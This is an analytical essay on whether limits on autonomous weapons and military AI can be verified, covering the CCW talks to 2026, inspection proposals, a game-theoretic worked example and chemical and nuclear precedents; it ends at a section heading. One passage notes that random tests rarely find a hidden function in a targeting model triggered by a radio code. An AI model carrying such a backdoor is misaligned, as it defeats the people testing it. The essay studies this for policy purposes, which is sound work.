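In May 2014 governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention has a separate protocol for each type of weapon it regulates, and none provides for international inspectors. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

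Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that, after three informal meetings of experts, the members set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. By then fourteen countries had called for a ban, according to Sauer. No government was openly arguing for developing the weapons, and only Israel and the United States had said that the weapons might bring benefits.

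The American position shows why verification mattered even with little open opposition. Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that his country would not let machines decide to kill, except where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare. He added that the United States might face a competitor more willing to do so, and would then have to decide how to compete. A ban could remove that worry only if the United States could check that the competitor was complying.

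Sauer doubted that anyone could easily know this, since full autonomy may come down to "merely flipping a software switch". To assess the various answers to this problem, suppose a state has 500 armed drones. Each one finds and tracks targets by itself but fires only when a remote operator approves. A software update would let the drones fire without approval, and the state says it has never installed the update. The drones and the damage they do look the same with or without it.

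### Regulation instead of a ban

In 2010, McGinnis had called verification of an agreement on AI weapons a nonstarter and concluded that states should not try to make such an agreement. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, reaches the milder conclusion that the weapons should be regulated instead of banned, partly because states might break a ban undetected.

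The comment puts more weight on what the major military powers would accept. The United States, China, Russia and India refused to join the Ottawa Treaty, which banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Yet states outside the treaty have generally followed the looser rules that the CCW adopted in 1996, which restrict where armies may lay mines and require the mines to have certain technical features. Similar rules for autonomous weapons might allow a robotic submarine to attack far from any civilians, but forbid autonomous weapons in cities until they could tell civilians from soldiers.

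For the 500 drones, these rules are no easier to verify than a ban. Suppose that drones may fire on their own at sea but not in cities, and one of them destroys a truck in a city. The state says that an operator approved the attack. Inspectors then have to find out whether that is true, just as they would under a ban. A rule against all drone attacks in cities would be easier to verify, because the location alone would prove a violation, but it would also forbid attacks by human operators.

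Regulation can reduce the temptation to cheat. A country that may lawfully use autonomous weapons at sea gives up less by obeying a ban on using them on land, so a smaller chance of getting caught may be enough to deter it from cheating. This works only if the permitted uses are the ones armed forces care about most. A country that wants autonomous weapons because its drones keep losing radio contact over a land battlefield would gain little from permission to use them at sea.

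### Bans that nobody inspects

Inspectors can't find a hidden software update, but that wouldn't matter much if states respected a ban on autonomous weapons as they respect the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets, which have no inspections.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 by how states check compliance. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, has no oversight. Under other agreements, an independent body verifies what states report, states report on themselves, or states only consult each other. States often sign agreements without oversight, but the figure does not measure whether they keep them, and Wan and colleagues consider agreements without enforcement fragile.

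Autonomous weapons differ from blinding lasers in more than their greater military value. Sauer noted that university laboratories and companies also work on autonomous robots for civilian purposes, so the technology will exist whatever armies promise. According to the Yale comment, a blinding laser causes unnecessary suffering however an army uses it, whereas some uses of autonomous weapons would endanger no civilians. Autonomous weapons may therefore provoke less of the public revulsion that helps sustain the older bans.

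These comparisons leave out that violations of the older bans often leave physical evidence. An expanding bullet makes a wound that a surgeon can recognise, and cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, leave unexploded ones on the ground, so doctors and journalists can do some of the work of inspectors. But if one of the 500 drones fires without approval, the missile and the crater are the same as after a lawful attack, so the victims can't tell that anyone broke the ban.

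This matters for the argument that a ban works by damaging the reputation of those who break it. Wan and colleagues make that argument about the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it, and both Russia and Ukraine have openly used the weapons, but Wan and colleagues maintain that using them now does real damage to a state's reputation. That damage occurs only if others know what the state did. The owner of the drones could deny everything, and an innocent state would have just as much trouble proving it was not responsible.

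A ban without inspectors could still influence the people inside a state who know whether it is complying. Sauer saw the beginnings of a social taboo against letting machines decide to kill, and he thought that the taboo could come before a treaty. Commanders also have a selfish reason to keep a person in charge, because autonomous weapons could kill their own side's soldiers faster than anyone could intervene. These pressures might stop a state from installing the update that would make its drones autonomous in peacetime. They are less reliable if the state is losing a war or believes that its enemy has already installed a similar update.

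### A weapons inspectorate

In *LAWS unto Themselves*, Bills (2014), then a law student at George Washington University, proposed a treaty to regulate autonomous weapons and two ways to monitor it. The stronger was an international inspectorate modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. States would declare their autonomous weapons and admit inspectors. The inspectors would examine the weapons, but not destroy them, to make sure that states were developing them with software able to make the decisions that international law requires.

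To approve a drone's software, inspectors would have to judge whether it could tell a soldier from a farmer carrying a tool, and whether it could weigh the military value of a target against the likely harm to civilians. This is harder than identifying a nerve agent from a sample, which a chemist can do. Sauer doubted that anyone could write software to make such judgments in the foreseeable future.

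Checking the 500 piloted drones would be simpler, because the inspectors would only need to find out whether the state had installed the update. Suppose they have approved one version of the software and recorded its hash. They arrive without warning, choose 50 drones at random and compare hashes. If 25 of the 500 carry the update, the inspectors have about a 93 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided they can be sure they are reading the software that actually runs.

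But if the state keeps the update on a server until a war begins, the inspectors will find nothing however many drones they check. The state would not yet have broken a ban on possessing autonomous weapons, unless the ban also covered preparations.

Bills's draft treaty also requires states to keep digital records for five years of where each autonomous weapon was, what ammunition it carried and when they released it. Unlike the glass boxes that Gubrud and Altmann proposed, these records need not show whether a person ordered the attack. The requirement applies only to autonomous weapons, so the owner of the 500 drones could avoid it by claiming that all of them are piloted. Bills left negotiators to decide whether a monitoring body could see the records.

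Bills decided against recommending the inspectorate because she thought the chemical weapons model suited a weapon that states had already agreed to eradicate. She preferred a system based on the UN Human Rights Council's periodic reviews of each country. Each state would report on its own conduct every four years, and UN officials would compile two more reports, one from UN sources and one from the comments of non-governmental organisations. After a hearing, the reviewing body would publish its findings, including advice on how to make a nearly lawful weapon fully lawful.

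Such a review might help a government that wanted to obey the law but was unsure how. It would do very little about a secret update, because the state would be the main source of information about its own software and outside organisations could hardly know more. Reviews four years apart would also fail Nitze's test, since a state could install the update, fight a war and remove it before the next review.

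### Hardware and numbers

If software is too easy to change, inspectors could check a feature that takes longer to change. Altmann favoured a ban on all armed vehicles without crews, which would make all 500 drones illegal whatever their software.

A treaty that permits piloted drones would have to rely on less obvious traits. The Yale comment suggests minimum standards for sensors and computing power, and a requirement that people can shut the weapon down. Inspectors could examine a camera or test a shut-off mechanism, but a good camera helps a human operator as much as a targeting program, and a drone that an operator can switch off may still fire before the operator does so. These features make autonomous weapons safer, but they don't show whether a drone is autonomous.

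Inspecting components, including the specialised AI chips that Kallenborn would look for, has the same drawback. The 500 drones already recognise and track targets for their operators, so they carry the chips needed for that, and the update may not require any others.

Counting drones is more useful, because a limit of 500 armed drones would cap the size of the autonomous force a state could create overnight, even though it would not stop the state from installing the update. Inspectors could also compare the number of drones with the number of control stations. If a state had 10,000 armed drones and stations for only 100 operators, it could not be planning to pilot all of them at once. Some might be spares, or might fly fixed routes to targets people had chosen in advance, so the mismatch would not prove a violation, but it would give inspectors a reason to ask questions.

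Both methods work best for large, expensive drones. Sauer expected future weapons to be cheap and disposable, perhaps 3D-printed, with their intelligence spread across a swarm. The number of weapons would then matter less than what they could do. He suggested that arms control should try to regulate specific practices instead of technologies or countable hardware.

The talks focused most on human control. Sauer's later article, *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), argues for a binding duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, although it concedes that the military value of autonomy is hard to give up in an "arms control winter". The article cites two reports on what such control should involve, one by the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) in 2019 and one published jointly by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC)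 in 2020. Even with an agreed standard, inspectors would need evidence of what the operator of a particular drone had done.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The expert group spent 2024 to 2026 drafting a "set of elements" that could become a treaty. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025) contains no verification clause. It says states should review the legality of their own weapons, and encourages them to exchange practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It would also require them to have internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the laws of war. No outside body would check any of this, and no state would have to report to the others.

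The group revised the text several times in 2026, and the UNODA page for the meetings lists a draft report from July, a revision from 3 September and a final report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) lists the parts of the July draft that the ICRC considers essential, including prohibitions, human judgement and control, testing, and a requirement that the weapons' operation be traceable. Traceability could produce the kind of records that a verification system needs, but the ICRC does not list inspections.

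The ICRC did not ask for any either. It proposed two additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The second rule would help investigators a little, because they can often see what a weapon hit. If one of the 500 drones struck a bus, the drone's owner could not claim that this was a lawful autonomous attack, but could still claim that an operator had ordered it. Investigators would again need to know whether a person had made the decision.

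The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair later told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Shortly before the adoption, he stated for the record that the group understood its definition of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system "is capable of", not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them.

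Under this reading, the owner of the 500 drones could not escape the definition by saying it intended them for human operators. If the drones already contained a locked autonomous mode, they would probably count as autonomous weapons. Their status would be less clear if the update existed only on a server. The definition also makes inspections more intrusive, since inspectors would have to look for a hidden capability, which Gubrud and Altmann had thought virtually impossible to rule out.

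Finding the capability would not prove a violation, either, because the December 2025 text does not ban autonomous weapons as such. It prohibits, for example, using them when their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. Inspectors who proved that a drone had fired on its own would still have to establish what its commander could have foreseen.

At the same September meeting, Türkiye said it understood that nothing in the report requires states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. No other delegation spoke when the chair invited further comments. Türkiye's position would rule out most software inspections, but not counting drones or collecting hashes.

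The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The members agreed to keep working on possible rules until 2028, with no guarantee that they will be binding.

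Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate outside the convention, as states did for cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues recommend doing this, with a deadline and with voting instead of consensus. Members could agree to inspect one another's drones, but their inspectors would have no right to enter countries that stayed out. Wan and colleagues accept that the largest military powers would not be bound at first.

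## Why AI was judged hard to verify, argument by argument

The objections to inspecting autonomous weapons were part of a broader case, made between about 2016 and 2022, that states could hardly verify limits on any kind of AI. One of the fullest accounts is *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), which Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They cited Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence among the sceptics, but thought states might still agree on some narrow limits.

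The case consists of seven arguments. Some apply mainly to weapons and others mainly to the development of AI models, and most had at least a partial answer before 2023.

### Software leaves no physical trace

Nuclear inspectors usually have something to measure, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI has no comparable test. The paper's example is a pair of Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The INF Treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

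CNAS had made the same point about weapons, noting that a "smart" bomb, missile or car may look just like a "dumb" one. The secret update to the 500 drones in the previous section, for example, did not change how they looked.

The best answer in 2022 was to limit something inspectors could see. If states feared swarms of small armed drones, CNAS suggested, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, not only those with nuclear warheads. Such a ban would also remove weapons nobody objects to, as would Altmann's proposed ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles.

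The argument is much weaker for the development of the largest models, because training them takes big data centres that use a lot of electricity. It still applies to small models that someone can train on a few ordinary machines.

### Permitted and forbidden work look the same

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their aircraft. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this partly to how closely civilian and military aviation resembled each other. A factory that made commercial aircraft could soon make bombers, so a rival that counted bombers in peacetime would learn little about how many it might face in a war. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and were easy to distinguish from other ships.

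AI resembles the aircraft more than the battleships. A program that recognises lorries in aerial photographs can count traffic or pick targets. A model trained to find a company's security flaws so they can be repaired also learns something about how to attack the company. An inspector who watched all of the training might be unable to tell a permitted project from a forbidden one, because the two may not differ until someone uses the model. The argument therefore applies to both weapons and development, and is probably harder to answer for development.

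CNAS replied that states had tried to regulate submarines and aircraft without restricting civilian engines. It attributed the failure of those attempts to how the weapons were used in war, not to any difficulty in defining a submarine. A treaty could likewise restrict one military application of AI without restricting the others. This helps if the application has a recognisable form, as a submarine does, but a targeting program does not have one.

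Close supervision can also distinguish uses that look alike. After 1919, Allied inspectors in Germany had to tell civil from military aviation, and Coe and Vaynman report that the British and the French thought the supervision worked. But Germany had lost the war and could not refuse the inspections, and Britain would not accept similar ones for itself.

### Nobody can say where the line is

Before inspectors can look for violations, the parties have to agree on what a violation is. CNAS contrasted "no gas", a rule any soldier can understand, with "no AI", which would be about as practical as a promise in the 1890s not to use industrial technology in war. Much military AI will not be in weapons. For example, software that predicts when a bomber's engines will fail lets an air force keep more bombers flying, and it is hard to say whether a treaty on military AI should cover it.

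Agreements with unclear limits have a poor record. Before the Second World War, states tried to allow submarines and bombers but forbid attacks on certain targets, and these limits collapsed once fighting began. Precise technical limits can fail too, especially for new weapons. The 1899 Hague delegates banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas in canisters, and Germany used this loophole in the First World War.

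To avoid such loopholes, CNAS recommended that rules for new technologies focus on a weapon's purpose, like the ban on lasers meant to blind people permanently. Such a rule still applies when engineers find another way to do the same thing, but it is hard to verify because inspectors cannot see a purpose. A limit on the number of operations used to train an AI model has the opposite problem. It is precise, and inspectors can compare it with a data centre's records, but as training methods improve, developers can build more dangerous models without exceeding it. For both weapons and AI development, the choice between a rule that lasts and one that inspectors can check remained unsolved in 2022.

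### Too many people have the technology

McGinnis feared AI research in garages, and later versions of this argument focused on the number of parties to an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union could settle much of the nuclear arms race between them. CNAS argued that many more actors would have to comply with an AI agreement, because AI is a civilian technology and widely available. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement for ten years, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90 per cent with two parties and about 36 per cent with twenty.

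The number of countries involved is partly a problem of persuasion rather than verification, since an agreement could fail because one country refused to join, even if inspectors did a perfect job in twenty others. For inspectors, the problem is the number of places where a violation could happen, which is very large for armed hobby drones and fairly small for the biggest training runs. CNAS named specialised chips as a possible exception because few companies can make them, although it thought the industry's future very uncertain.

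The argument was still being made after 2022. Fujimoto and Benz repeat a 2023 warning by Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A government that signed a treaty would have to control its companies before it could promise anything about their conduct.

### Inspectors can't read a trained model

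An inspector usually cannot work out what a model will do by examining its weights, even if the host hands over everything, whereas blueprints are enough to work out a missile's range.

Testing gives inspectors some assurance, but it is limited. A treaty might require a drone's targeting model to hold fire when soldiers surrender. If the model passes 3,000 tests drawn at random from realistic situations, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than one such situation in a thousand. But they will learn almost nothing about a hidden function that is triggered by a particular radio code, because random tests are unlikely to include the code.

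For weapons, the main reply before 2023 was that inspectors do not always need to understand the software. States could agree on how robotic warships must behave near other ships, for example, and let each navy program them as it liked. CNAS conceded that this works only for behaviour that others can observe. A rival could not watch how a state used AI in the command of its nuclear weapons. For development, a limit on the size of training runs avoids the problem because an inspector can count operations without knowing what the model learned, but a limit on dangerous abilities would require that knowledge.

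Researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability have since tried to translate the inner workings of models into concepts people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz wrote in 2026 that the field's methods were still too immature to give conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. A treaty would need at least such evidence, since the experts would come from rival countries.

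### A state can undo its compliance overnight

A state can install forbidden software after inspectors leave, and it can do so on many weapons far faster than it could build new missiles. CNAS therefore said intrusive inspections would be a "weak solution" until someone solved this problem, even if states were willing to admit inspectors.

Possible remedies included devices that monitor the software continuously and chips with the permitted program permanently built in. CNAS mentioned in a note that continuous monitoring has its own danger. On the eve of a war, a state might install a harmless update to improve its weapons. The monitor would raise an alarm, and the other side might conclude that the state was breaking the agreement just when both sides most feared an attack.

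The argument was first made about weapons, but a similar one applies to AI development. Even if inspectors watched a laboratory delete a forbidden model, they could not know whether someone had kept a copy. Verifying that nobody trains the model is more promising than verifying that nobody still has it, provided inspectors notice the training before it ends.

### Proof of compliance gives away secrets

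The remaining argument applies to weapons and development, and Coe and Vaynman built a general theory around it. They asked why states so often pay for arms races when an agreement would leave both sides richer. They found the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere.

Iraq could have done this before the American invasion of 2003. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so mainly to protect Saddam Hussein. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also guarded him, so inspectors could not investigate one activity without learning about the other. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

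An agreement that relies on inspections therefore has to meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating that they deter it. The security requirement is that inspectors must not learn so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the agreement. Both can be met only if the lowest level of monitoring that deters cheating is no higher than the highest level that is safe for the inspected state.

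### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, but they satisfy the conditions in Coe and Vaynman's model. Two states, a monitor and a host, divide something worth 100 points over the whole future, and each values a point next year at 0.9 points today. Without an agreement, a war or an arms race leaves the monitor with 55 points and the host with 40, and wastes 5. The host can also try to develop a new weapon. Each attempt uses up 1 point and has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within a year. If it succeeds, the host can expect 80 points from a conflict.

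Let *d* be the chance that inspectors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. In the first case, inspections reveal few other secrets and move only 3*d* points from the host to the monitor if there is a conflict. The monitor can get 55 + 3*d* by breaking the agreement, so it will keep the agreement only if it gets at least that much. That leaves at most 45 − 3*d* for the host.

The host compares this with two ways of cheating:

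- It can try to build the weapon while the inspectors are there. If they catch it, the monitor responds with what it has learned, and the host gets 40 − 3*d*. If they miss the attempt, the agreement continues. On average the host gets −1.1 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × [*d*(40 − 3*d*) + (1 − *d*)(45 − 3*d*)], which is about 47.4 − 7.2*d*. (The cost is 1.1 and not 1 because the host pays a year before it sees any benefit.)
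- It can expel the inspectors and then start building. If the attempt fails, the monitor responds without any help from inspections. On average the host gets −1.1 + 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40, or about 42.9.

In the second case, inspections reveal twice as much, moving 6*d* points instead of 3*d*, and everything else is the same. The table shows what the host would get from each choice.

| Secrets revealed | Chance of detection | Complying | Cheating in secret | Expelling inspectors | What the host does |
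|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 50% | 43.5 | 43.8 | 42.9 | Cheats in secret |
| Few | 65% | 43.1 | 42.7 | 42.9 | Complies |
| Few | 80% | 42.6 | 41.6 | 42.9 | Expels inspectors |
| Many | 30% | 43.2 | 44.4 | 42.9 | Cheats in secret |
| Many | 50% | 42.0 | 42.4 | 42.9 | Expels inspectors |
| Many | 65% | 41.1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | Expels inspectors |

When inspections reveal few secrets, an agreement is possible if the chance of detection is between about 57 and 70 per cent. When they reveal many, inspectors would need at least a 61 per cent chance of detection to deter secret cheating, but the host can tolerate no more than about 35 per cent, so no agreement is possible even though both states would be better off with one.

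If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, any chance of detecting cheating above about 53 per cent would be enough to support an agreement. Coe and Vaynman prove more generally that, in such cases, some level of imperfect monitoring is always enough, however tempting it is to cheat. They assume that inspectors never accuse an innocent state, and note that frequent false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain. That qualification is significant for AI, because a permitted project might easily look like a forbidden one.

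In the model, the other obstacles to verifying AI also make this one worse. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to make, scattered over many sites or similar to civilian goods, and software has all of these traits. Inspectors have to search more places more closely to have the same chance of detecting a violation, so they learn more secrets. Inspectors of a military drone, for example, might learn which camouflage its targeting model fails to recognise, and their own army could then use that camouflage on its tanks.

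The INF Treaty was the best precedent for a reply. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed closer monitoring of a single missile factory, using a sensor that disclosed little beyond the type of missile. Coe and Vaynman also suggest neutral inspectors who report only whether a state has complied, although Iraq's experience shows why a state might not trust them. Cryptographers hoped to find a similar way to check facts about software while disclosing little else.

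### What states have managed to limit

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Almost all had civilian uses, so that alone could not have ruled out an agreement. They separated two features that the term "dual use" usually combines. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets the monitoring would expose.

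Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, because the same plant can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb. But the technology is not very integrated, so an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host's tanks or aircraft, and states have accepted intrusive inspections. Shipping is highly integrated, but a battleship looks so different from a merchant ship that rivals could monitor the naval treaties without inspections.

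Agreements almost never succeeded for technologies that were highly integrated and whose military and civilian uses were hard to distinguish. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", and put cyber weapons, recent drones and modern biotechnology in it. The one exception was the treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspections. AI is not one of their cases, but image recognition and similar software seem to belong there too.

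A technology can also leave the zone or enter it. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as nuclear missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not, so the two countries could agree on limits without inspections. Satellites entered the zone as they became more versatile and more widely used. AI might leave it if dangerous systems come to need equipment that ordinary ones do not.

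CNAS looked at a longer history and a broader set of conditions. It drew on the work of two legal scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both thought that a weapon's military effectiveness was the most important obstacle to limiting it. For CNAS itself, states must want an agreement and the agreement must be feasible. Whether states want one depends on how useful the weapon is compared with how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. Feasibility depends on a clear rule, the practical ability to obey it in war, some way to check that others are obeying, and needing the cooperation of only a few countries. Earlier agreements on similar weapons also help.

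Military AI did badly on most of these criteria. Armed forces expected it to transform warfare and were reluctant to give it up before they knew what it could do. A horror comparable to gas in the First World War might have created a desire for a ban, but AI had not yet caused one. Rules were unclear, compliance was hard to observe and many countries had the technology. But few armed forces depended on AI yet, and states find it easier to forgo a weapon before their military relies on it.

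The same history weakens the case that verification is the decisive problem. CNAS found that an agreement could succeed without formal inspections, as long as states could observe each other in some other way, and that most successful bans covered weapons of limited military value. If that pattern holds, better inspections alone would not persuade states to give up a form of AI that wins wars. They might help with uses that all states fear, such as some uses in the control of nuclear weapons, but those are also among the hardest for outsiders to observe.

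### Fixing one problem can worsen another

By 2026 the discussion had moved toward large training runs. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare every training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. He accepts that the data centres are visible and that few suppliers make the chips, so the older arguments that AI leaves no trace and that everyone has it are weaker for large training runs.

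Permitted and forbidden work are still hard to separate, because the same data centre may serve commercial research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The line between them still moves, because better methods get more out of the same number of operations, and some models gain new abilities from extra computing during use, without another training run. A violation is also still hard to undo. Daley writes that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after someone has copied the finished model, they learn of it too late for the discovery to serve as a warning.

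His main claim is that these problems make each other worse. A state that fears spying shares less data. The other side is then less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help. AI that can detect a hidden training run from records of chip and electricity use might also reveal how fast a laboratory works or how reliable a country's computers are, and it could do the same with old records years later. In the worked example, this could turn the case with few secrets into the case with many, and rule out an agreement that was possible with worse technology.

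Domestic politics can drive the same cycle. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty was acceptable, not findings from seismology. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it.

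The INF negotiations are a reason to doubt that the cycle is inevitable, because the United States ended up asking for less access than it had first demanded. This was possible because engineers found a measurement that revealed one fact about a missile and very little else. Daley wants the same for AI. He calls this "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to check exactly what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He reports that researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six narrow verification tasks, but whether a whole monitoring system could withstand a determined state is, in his word, "conjecture".

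## What was borrowed from chemical and nuclear inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already inspect private industry in most of the world. The OPCW visits chemical plants, and the IAEA visits nuclear power stations, fuel factories and laboratories. Both look for cheating while protecting their hosts' secrets, so people who wanted to verify an AI agreement turned to them for methods. But their inspectors look for particular substances, and AI inspectors would need to look for something else.

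### Chemical inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps as a weapon. Its three lists, called schedules, determine what governments and companies must report. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin. Industry uses the chemicals in Schedule 2 in modest amounts and those in Schedule 3 in large amounts. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is in Schedule 3 because manufacturers need it to make plastics.

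Companies that handle enough of these chemicals report to their government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW. Inspectors then visit the declared sites to check the declaration. Independent laboratories analyse samples and must keep passing proficiency tests to remain on the OPCW's list, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). Local officials escort the inspectors. In India, the National Authority CWC expects its escorts to protect the plant's confidential information and clear up the inspectors' doubts.

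A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection, even at a site nobody has declared. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the timetable:

1. The OPCW tells the host which site the inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they arrive in the country.
2. Within 12 hours of their arrival, the host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
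3. The host and the inspectors negotiate the boundary of the area to inspect. Meanwhile, inspectors who have reached the site watch its exits.
4. The host must give them access no later than 108 hours after they arrived in the country.

Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals. The host may also ask them to choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspected violation.

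Some of these rules would work badly for AI. Traces of a nerve agent can remain in pipes and soil for a long time, but a state could delete a model or send it abroad well within 108 hours. Inspectors may search departing lorries but not people or their private cars, so someone could carry out a trained model on a pocket-sized drive. Letting a site log off its computers would hide what AI inspectors had come to see. The limit on sample analysis is a better precedent, because it lets a laboratory answer one question without revealing what else the plant makes.

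### Nuclear accounting

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that they are not turning civilian uranium or plutonium into bombs. Much of this checking is bookkeeping, in which each facility lists the type, quantity, form and location of its material, and inspectors compare the list with what they find.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships out 40 kg. It should have 310 kg left. If inspectors find only 301 kg, 9 kg is unaccounted for. Some of the gap may be measurement error, but it is large enough to matter, since the IAEA assumes 8 kg of plutonium is enough for one weapon. According to Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification, which describes the system in detail, critics think much less would be enough.

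Inspectors cannot measure everything precisely, so they take quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect whether a lot of material has been removed from a few. They also measure a random sample more carefully, in case someone has taken a little from each. For the most sensitive materials, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. It applies Nitze's test of timely detection by visiting every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could make a weapon from the material.

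The IAEA relies on seals and cameras between visits so that inspectors can trust their last count without reopening every container. The agency checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020.

### How Iraq changed the system

This bookkeeping covered only material and facilities that states had declared. Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings that inspectors visited. Outsiders discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

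Baker gives several reasons why the negotiators left such a large gap. They expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them, and they thought few countries could build everything a bomb programme needs. They believed that states would never let inspectors go wherever they liked, and that the IAEA had no good way to find hidden sites.

After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA negotiated a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that choose to adopt it must report more of their nuclear industry, including factories that make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can also ask to visit almost any location and wipe surfaces to collect particles of nuclear material.

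The IAEA still needs to know where to look. Baker identified four states where it had investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the investigations began mainly with tips from intelligence agencies. Iraq was a special case because the UN Security Council had given the inspectors extra powers there. Even with the protocol, proving that a state has hidden nothing is slow. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

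### Who borrowed which tools

Several proposals for AI before 2023 used similar tools, though their authors did not always take them directly from these two inspectorates.

| Tool | Similar proposal for AI | What takes the place of the controlled substance |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and routine visits | Bills (2014) | Autonomous weapons |
| Inspection after a suspicious event | Gubrud and Altmann (2013) | The record of an attack |
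| Seals and cameras | Gubrud and Altmann (2013) | The recorders at the console and on the weapon |
| Managed access | Mittelsteadt (2021) | The parts of a weapon's software that control the use of force |
| Accounting for quantities | Writers on computing power, from about 2018 | AI chips |

Bills borrowed most openly, modeling her inspectorate on the Chemical Weapons Convention's. Mittelsteadt's idea resembles managed access because inspectors would examine only a few parts of a drone's software.

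Other works drew on the IAEA as an institution more than on its inspection tools. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A 2019 paper by Nindler and a 2021 work by Chesterman are among those that discuss the IAEA as a model. Chesterman also recognised that the model has limits, because software is harder to monitor and control than nuclear material and no AI disaster had alarmed governments as the bombing of Hiroshima did.

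None of the proposals in the table has anything like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sort chemicals partly by how widely they are used for peaceful purposes. If negotiators drew up similar schedules for AI chips, nearly all chips would belong in the equivalent of Schedule 3, which covers chemicals with large-scale commercial uses, such as phosgene.

### Are chips like uranium?

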